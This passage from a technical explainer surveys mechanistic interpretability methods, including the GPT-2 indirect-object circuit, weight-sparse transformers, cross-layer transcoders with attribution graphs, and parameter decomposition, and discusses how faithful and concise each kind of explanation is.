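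- Four S-inhibition heads act at the end of the prompt. They pick up this signal and make later heads attend less to "John".
- Three name mover heads, also at the end, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit has 26 heads. Some of the others detect the repeated name in a different way. Two heads lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may limit the penalty when the model is wrong. Eight backup heads take over the copying when the name movers are off, so switching off all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%. This redundancy may come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

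To test the circuit, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. They also replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads at tokens where those heads have no role in the circuit. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original difference.

They also ran a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared their behaviour. For some sets of heads, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit is missing something relevant. A simpler circuit with about half as many heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete, so a circuit can match the model's score better and still be a worse explanation.

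### Four per cent of the weights

An attention head in GPT-2 small has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, which makes 196,608 weights. The 26 heads therefore have 5.1 million of the model's 124.4 million parameters. The rest are distributed as follows:

| Part of GPT-2 small | Weights | Share | In the test of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads in the circuit | 5.1 million | 4.1% | Active at selected tokens |
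| 118 other heads | 23.2 million | 18.6% | Replaced by averages |
| MLPs | 56.6 million | 45.5% | Left running |
| Token and position embeddings | 39.4 million | 31.7% | Left in place |
| Biases and normalisation | 0.1 million | 0.1% | Left in place |

The embeddings are the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers.

Wang and colleagues only partly explain even this 4%. They describe what the 26 heads attend to and what information they pass on, but not how each of the 196,608 weights in a head contributes. They checked the name movers' weights by computing what these heads would output if they attended fully to a name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They didn't check the duplicate token heads this way, and they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The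 same heads may also do other things on other kinds of text.

The test shows that the task doesn't depend much on how the other 118 heads respond to particular names, but it doesn't show what those heads do. Their averages still contain whatever a template's sentences share, including the information that a name should come next.

Switching off any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but switching off all of them together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role to future work.

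Running the circuit therefore takes far more than 4% of the weights. The circuit's heads, the MLPs and the embeddings make up about 81% of the model, and the averages for the other heads are also needed. Removing the embeddings of words that never occur in the prompts would leave about half of the model.

### What the circuit makes shorter

The behaviour can be described in one line of code, which chooses the name that occurs only once. For these prompts, this rule predicts which of the two names GPT-2 small prefers 99.3% of the time, but not how strongly the model prefers that name. Anyone could find the rule by looking at the outputs, without knowing anything about attention heads.

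The circuit instead gives a short description of part of the mechanism. Specifying which 26 of the 144 heads are involved takes about 95 bits, and describing their roles takes a few paragraphs. The heads' weights take up 82 million bits at 16 bits per weight. The short description helps a person follow what happens, but nobody could rebuild the heads from it.

An account of the mechanism can also help predict behaviour outside the original prompts. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the other name too, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues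 admit that people could have found such examples without the circuit.

This is some evidence against the view that trained networks have no compact description at any level. But the task requires a procedure and almost no facts, whereas Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about everything a network does. If a network's behaviours include a long tail of rare ones, the list of circuits that explain them would have a long tail too. An explanation of one model also doesn't automatically apply to another. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads affect the output directly, but some of them don't attend to either name.

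### Scores that depend on the test

The 87% figure also depends on how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, while still distinguishing token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Replacing ablated activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

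A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a much higher score.

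Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two used the same method. They recommend testing a circuit made of connections by ablating connections. They think many other choices of method have no clearly right answer, so researchers should state exactly what they did.

The variation between prompts is more worrying because choosing a method doesn't remove it. The circuit recovered far more than 100% of the logit difference on some prompts and far less on others. An average of 87% can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit doesn't behave like the model, just as an average loss can hide large changes on a few inputs.

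### Many circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits can pass the same test. In a small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error when run alone. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose states matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. This gave another 159 explanations, with perfect matches for both algorithms.

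Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, so these counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. But the two algorithms use different steps, and the tests couldn't show which one the network uses.

The problem got worse in wider networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These are underestimates because the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think someone would have to show why.

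Looking only at final answers makes it harder to tell circuits apart. Suppose a positive output from a network counts as the answer "1". If the network outputs 4 and two circuits output 3.9 and 0.1, both circuits give the right answer, but a small change to the input could make the second one wrong. The indirect-object circuit has a milder version of this problem. The full model's average logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary" over "John", while the circuit's 3.10 corresponds to about 22 to 1.

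Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't reliably solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues ask whether to reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron. They also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict or control a network. That is reasonable for descriptions of behaviour, since many programs compute |x| and any of them will do. But a description of the mechanism should identify the steps this network takes, and two accounts with conflicting steps can't both be right.

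A stricter test can rule out some of the wrong accounts. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) require an explanation to be a program with the same stages as the network. At every stage, the program's result must match the network's on nearly all inputs from a stated distribution, and replacing the network's result with the program's must rarely change the final answer. They test the stages both individually and in sequence because small errors can accumulate. If ten stages are each wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 10%. They applied the test to two small transformers, one that does modular addition and one that decides whether a logical formula can be true. To pass, the indirect-object circuit would also need an account of the MLPs.

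### Networks trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train networks that are more likely to have small circuits, instead of searching for such circuits in ordinary networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

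This also makes the description of the weights much shorter. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits for its position and 16 for its value. A matrix with a million entries then takes about 27,000 bits instead of 16 million.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at a chosen level when every other component was fixed at its average output over the training data. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models (ordinary models, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well.

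One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another gives a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. This explains individual weights, which the indirect-object circuit didn't. Still, the explanation covers only nine of the 41 connections these components have to the rest of the network.

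A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in similarly capable dense models. But the main components of this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

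Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models that perform equally well, and Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team describes having to train special models as a downside they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

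A sparse model is also a different network, so its circuits don't explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its internal activity into that of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that the dense model contains similar signals, but not that it computes them in the same way.

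The circuits also may not explain the sparse models themselves. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiments on models trained on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

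Drori then used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In every sentence used to search for circuits, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The original model wasn't doing this, since it was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. But many of the circuits were almost always wrong in that case, so they had matched the model's behaviour on the search prompts by a different mechanism.

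Drori mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but now thinks the averages Gao and colleagues used might have given more faithful ones. With averages, even the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter points out that a search that switches off everything outside the circuit at once can remove several important components whose effects happen to cancel out, and recommends switching off random or deliberately unfavourable subsets instead. Drori's criticism applies to the search method, and sparse training may still be useful with a better one.

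Others have continued to look for circuits in dense models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express this activity in more interpretable units. If so, a circuit in a dense model may involve few neurons, though each of them still has hundreds of nonzero weights.

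In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights without choosing a task first. They set an MLP weight to zero, found where in a large body of text this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most a quarter.

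About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably in a model by Gao and colleagues, and about 10% did in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation.

At least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights, which perform all of the model's computation, failed the test. Some failed because they barely affect the model, which makes any rule hard to verify. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed. These figures exclude the zeros, which do nothing. If the zeros counted as explained, over 99% of the weights in a 99% sparse model would be explained.

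## Replacement models: larger dictionaries, shorter accounts of each prompt

A weight-sparse model is easier to read, but it is a new network. To study an existing network, researchers can replace the parts that are hardest to read and keep the rest. In a language model, those parts are the MLPs, whose role the indirect-object circuit did not explain. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

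### Transcoders

A transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, like a distilled student whose teacher is a single layer. It has many more units than the MLP has neurons, and researchers call these units features. For each token, it works as follows:

1. Each feature multiplies the numbers entering the MLP by its own list of weights, the encoder, and adds up the products. It stays at zero unless the total exceeds a threshold.
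2. Each active feature has another list of weights, the decoder. The transcoder multiplies this list by the feature's activity and adds up the results for all active features. The sum is its guess at the MLP's output.
3. During training, the learning rule adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the guess and the real output, plus a penalty on active features.

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token. People label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

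This design is a per-layer transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version to study models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Each feature still reads its input at one layer, but it has a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one. The guess at the output of layer ℓ is then

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

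where a(k) lists the activities of the features in layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains their decoders for layer ℓ.

This is because models often strengthen the same signal in one layer after another, and per-layer transcoders need a new copy of the feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. On an analogy about capitals, the path from prompt to answer averaged 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

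### How often the full replacement agrees

The full replacement model replaces every MLP with transcoders and computes attention as usual. Each feature's input now contains the errors of earlier layers, so the errors can build up.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small research model with 18 layers. Their largest transcoder for it had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The full replacement model picked the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because a small error rarely changes a confident prediction.

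In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 97.3% to 98.7% agreement between the replacement and original models for four Qwen-3 language models. They used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. The average divergence between the two models' probabilities was at most 0.0026, roughly the divergence when a 90% probability falls to 88%.

The tests behind these figures are very different, so the figures don't show that transcoders improved from 50% to 98%. Mao and colleagues used 150 prompts per model, so their figures amount to two to four disagreements. The prompts came from three templates, in which the model extracts a fact about a user, chooses an operation (add, update, delete or do nothing), or answers a question from stored facts. Each prompt ended with the opening of a structured answer, which leaves the model much less choice than ordinary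 text does. Mao and colleagues also define their replacement model as having frozen attention and error terms, but don't state whether they switched these off for the test. With both switched on, the match would be exact apart from rounding, however bad the transcoders were.

Tests without error terms on other kinds of model had mixed results. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 MLPs of an image generator without changing its attention. In a visual comparison on 10 prompts, the new images kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image-recognition model stayed close to its normal performance when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

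### An exact match on one prompt

Since the full replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things:

- the attention scores of every head
- the factors by which the model rescales its numbers between layers
- the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's guess, for every layer and token

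They then freeze the scores and rescaling factors at their recorded values and add the recorded differences back as error terms. The local replacement model therefore exactly reproduces all the original model's outputs on this prompt.

This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always produced zeros would match too, because the error terms would contain the entire output of every MLP. The useful measure is how much of the computation goes through the features rather than the error terms.

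With the attention scores and rescaling frozen, the total entering each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, so each contribution can be measured. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a later feature contributes 1 to that later feature's total. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs.

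For example, the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, has parallel paths. Some features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Others respond to the approximate sizes of the two numbers and activate features for sums near 92. Together, these sum features favour 95.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the parts that influence the output least, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes. They then group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the main paths. They don't measure how much of the behaviour this diagram explains, because it often leaves out dull but necessary steps.

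To check a graph, the researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether later features respond as the graph predicts. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit the same pattern, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off.

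The researchers also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). After more layers, the effects differed much more. So a graph can be a good guide to which features matter and still be wrong about how a change spreads through the network.

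### What errors and frozen attention leave out

The transcoder's errors appear in the graph as nodes that influence other nodes but are not influenced by any. One score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error. On a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", the score was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with per-layer ones.

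On unusual text, error nodes can make up most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another, because they freeze the attention scores. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally" because an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the answer. Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows information arriving from option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen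 and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for such prompts. Older methods that study attention heads directly could explain the "Aunt Sally" case.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, and tens of millions of other features were inactive too.

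### Thirty times the weights

A replacement model is much larger than the original network. If each layer of a 12-layer model of width 768, like GPT-2 small, is given 24,576 features, each encoder or decoder matrix has 768 × 24,576 weights, or 18.9 million. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, defines a separate decoder matrix for each pair of layers. Layer 1 writes to 12 layers, layer 2 to 11, and so on, which makes 78 decoder matrices.

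| | Encoder matrices | Decoder matrices | Weights | Compared with the MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLPs | – | – | 57 million | 1 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 12 | 12 | 453 million | 8 times |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 12 | 78 | 1.7 billion | 30 times |

The original's attention heads and embeddings stay in place, and the graphs don't explain how the heads choose where to attend. The MLP weights disappear from the account without an explanation, because the transcoder imitates what they do using other weights. (Parameter subcomponents, by contrast, are pieces of the original matrices.)

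A replacement model shortens the list of what happens on one prompt. The example model has 36,864 MLP neurons, and listing their activities for one token at 16 bits each takes 590,000 bits. If 100 of the transcoder's 294,912 features are active instead, identifying them takes about 1,300 bits and listing their activities takes another 1,600, so the list is about 200 times shorter.

However, this assumes that the receiver already has the 1.7 billion weights and knows what the features mean. It also leaves out the error terms, which for one token are 768 numbers in each of 12 layers, or 147,000 bits. Without them, the short list describes the mechanism only approximately, and making the list exact by adding them takes as many bits as sending the MLPs' outputs.

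An account of one prompt also doesn't cover the next one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe the connections between features without reference to any prompt. This worked fairly well for two-digit addition, where most connections between the relevant features made sense. But the 18-layer model's transcoder has 2,931 features that are prominent on such sums, although the task is just a + b. Outside narrow areas like this, the connections were mostly hard to interpret. Millions of features write to and read from the same few thousand numbers or fewer, so nearly every pair has some connection, including many pairs that are never active together.

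### A memorised data point

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs perfectly and still use a different mechanism. Olah demonstrated this by extending the absolute-value example to a list of many numbers. The original network replaces each number xᵢ with |xᵢ|, using a pair of neurons per number as before. Each number is usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such lists finds the right features by itself.

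Olah then repeated one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in about 5% of the training data. The original network processes p like any other list, using three neurons for its three ones. The transcoder learned a feature specific to p that outputs the whole list. It therefore uses one active feature instead of three whenever p appears, which reduces the penalty.

To see how this works, take a feature with the activity

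ReLU(10·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 29)

which it adds to each of the first three outputs. At p the activity is 30 − 29 = 1, so the outputs are 1, 1 and 1, as they should be. On almost every other list the three numbers add up to less than 2.9, and the feature stays silent. In Olah's experiment, the transcoder's ordinary features for these three positions also shifted so that they didn't fire on p.

The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.01, the original raises its first output by 0.01 and leaves the others alone. The memorising feature raises all three outputs by 0.1. A table of these sensitivities, of every output to every input, is called the Jacobian. Around p, the top left corner of the two tables looks like this:

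| | Original: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Memorising feature: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Olah's remedy is to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training objective. Computing the full Jacobians for a large layer would take too much computation, so training compares only how the two layers respond to a small change in a random direction. Averaged over many directions, this is equivalent to comparing the full Jacobians. In the toy model, the memorising feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the three positions remained slightly off.

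Whether this would work in a language model is uncertain. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and points out that a transcoder could match the Jacobian spuriously by adding rarely active features with large weights, which change it with little penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a real model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain traces of those other concepts, which a clean description should leave out.

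### Skipped steps

A per-layer transcoder can't diverge far from the original model, because it has to match the model's state after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge more, since an early feature can write a later layer's output before the model has done the intermediate computation. A small group of researchers argues that the training penalty encourages this.

They built a network by hand that takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

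ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1, and if they're equal, both output 0. The other two do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron that adds these four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. In the original network, the answer depends on the results of the first layer, and removing the second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Per-layer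 transcoders trained on the same network captured this intermediate step.

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use helps explain this. It depends on a feature's activity and on the length of its decoders joined into one vector. Four decoders of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, so one early feature that writes to four layers is penalized at most half as much as four features that write to one layer each.

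Some evidence suggests the same tendency in real language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly over all layers.

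The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for forms of "sell" combine with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Those general features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. The researchers found no similar general features in the cross-layer graph, so that graph makes the continuation look like pure memorisation.

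Nobody knows the true mechanism here, so the per-layer transcoders might include a step that the model doesn't take. One reader cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers agreed that this would be a useful test, but replied that two different mechanisms can give the same answers on every input, as two methods of multiplication do. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this transcoder missed one feature. A third had tried adding up the lengths of the decoders separately, which should remove the discount for writing to many layers. This barely changed how active features were distributed over the layers of a Qwen 3 model, which is informal evidence against the discount as the main cause.

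Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same risk in their Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, and the cross-layer graph couldn't show this. The cross-layer graph's shorter path is easier to follow, but it is wrong if the model does go back and forth between these features.

### Pruned neurons

The larger dictionary may also be less necessary than it seems. Ameisen and colleagues set a model's less active neurons to zero and found that transcoders clearly beat the neurons that remained. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated this comparison on Gemma 3 4B and at first got the same result. They then trained one small correction, a matrix that multiplies the remaining neurons' output.

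With this correction, the pruned neurons gave output probabilities closer to the original model's than transcoders did, but they were much worse at reconstructing the MLPs' outputs. Both can be true because later layers don't use everything an MLP produces. Suppose an MLP outputs two numbers and the rest of the model ignores the second. A replacement that gets the first number right and the second badly wrong has a large reconstruction error but doesn't change the model's answer. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter for the model's behaviour.

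The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained to match the output probabilities directly, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction. But the cross-layer transcoder is also much larger. In the 12-layer example, it has 1.7 billion weights, while the MLPs have 57 million and the correction, a 768 × 768 matrix for every layer, adds 7 million.

Many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but well over half of feature activity. They also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, so by the standard Olah proposes, they are the part of the transcoder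 most likely to reflect the real mechanism.

The other features depend heavily on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds, about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 32,000 had a close match in another run, compared with only about 2% in a dictionary of a million. A dictionary that changes this much between runs can't be a description of the network alone, even if each version reconstructs the layer well.

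Transcoders do have an advantage with narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the unit that best detected each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. The phrase appeared in that text 75.6% of the time for transcoder features, and almost never for neurons. Neurons are also harder to label from their weaker activations, where they respond to several different things.

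## Parameter decomposition: explaining behaviour with the network's own weights

A transcoder imitates an MLP with new weights, so the explanation doesn't use the original weights. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights, and searches for a split in which the network needs only a few parts to process each input.

In the 100-neuron network, one part could contain the three numbers of the neuron for positive inputs, another the three for negative inputs, and a third the 294 numbers of the silent neurons. If x is 0.5, the network needs only the first part, so setting the other two to zero leaves the output at 0.5. No input between −1 and 1 needs the third part. There are as many weights as before, but grouping them this way shows which ones matter for which input.

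### Few parts for each input

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of three closely related methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. They want a split with three properties:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
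- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
- Each part is simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions within a layer.

The first property is stricter than matching the network's behaviour, because different weights can give the same behaviour. The other two come from the principle that the shortest description of the data is best. Here, that means keeping the description of the parts the network uses on a typical input as short as possible. For example, a network may use many neurons across several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. Braun and colleagues argue that a single part can still contain this fact, and that removing the part should change nothing when the network isn't using the fact.

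For each input, their method estimates how much each part affects the output, based on how fast the output changes when that part changes slightly. It keeps only the few parts with the largest estimates, runs the network with their sum as its weights, and adjusts those parts so that the output matches the original network's. Two further penalties push the parts to add up to the original weights and to stay simple.

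Researchers tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compresses its input values into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs them. In a version with five input values, usually only one of them above zero, and two numbers in the middle, the first matrix has two rows and five columns. The method splits this matrix into its five columns, so an input with one value above zero needs only one part. Splitting it into its two rows would give fewer parts in total, but nearly every input would need both. The method also recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in a network that computes more functions than it has neurons and in one that spreads such functions over several layers.

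However, each part contains as many numbers as the network has weights, so splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would require 280 billion numbers.

### Rank-one subcomponents

The second method, stochastic parameter decomposition, followed in June 2025 and uses much smaller parts. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each defined by two lists of numbers, v and u. A rank-one matrix multiplies each number in its input by the matching number in v, adds the products, and multiplies u by the total. If v = (1, 2) and u = (3, 1), the input (5, 1) gives a total of 5 + 2 = 7 and an output of (21, 7). For a matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a rank-one piece needs only 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million.

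Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed the third method, adversarial parameter decomposition. Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They call the rank-one pieces subcomponents, and write each matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Here uvᵀ is the rank-one matrix made from u and v. The remainder, Δ, is the difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents, so adding it to them always gives exactly W. Because Δ can be as complicated as W, it could in principle contain the whole matrix, with the subcomponents contributing nothing. To prevent this, training penalises the squares of Δ's entries and requires the network to work without Δ.

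### Testing whether a subcomponent matters

The two later methods use a second neural network to predict which subcomponents the original network needs for a given input. The second network takes in the original network's internal activity and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at each token. A subcomponent with g = 1 has to stay at full strength, but removing some or all of one with g = 0 should make no difference.

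To check these predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a strength

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is any number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the strength is always 1. If g is 0, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0. The network then runs with the altered weights, and training compares its output probabilities with the original's.

Every combination of strengths should pass this test, which is a stricter requirement than being able to remove all the unimportant subcomponents together. For example, in the pairs of neurons that cancel each other out, removing both neurons leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Both neurons therefore count as important if each is a separate part.

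No one can try every combination, so the stochastic method picks r at random, which tests typical combinations but can miss the worst ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with only random strengths, a badly chosen combination could make the network's predictions worse than random guessing. Their adversarial method adds a search for values of r that make the match as bad as possible, while training adjusts the subcomponents and importances to keep it good.

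Giving the opponent complete freedom would make the test too strict. Suppose an input doesn't need 1,000 of the subcomponents. Half of them add 0.01 to some number and half subtract 0.01, so they cancel out. An opponent that removes all the negative ones changes the number by 5, which might alter the output even though no single subcomponent matters. Finding such a combination requires fitting the strengths to one input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition with strengths that the opponent must choose for a whole batch of 128 texts at once.

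Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

1. the mismatch in output under the opponent's strengths
2. the mismatch under random strengths
3. a penalty on importance, the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and tokens
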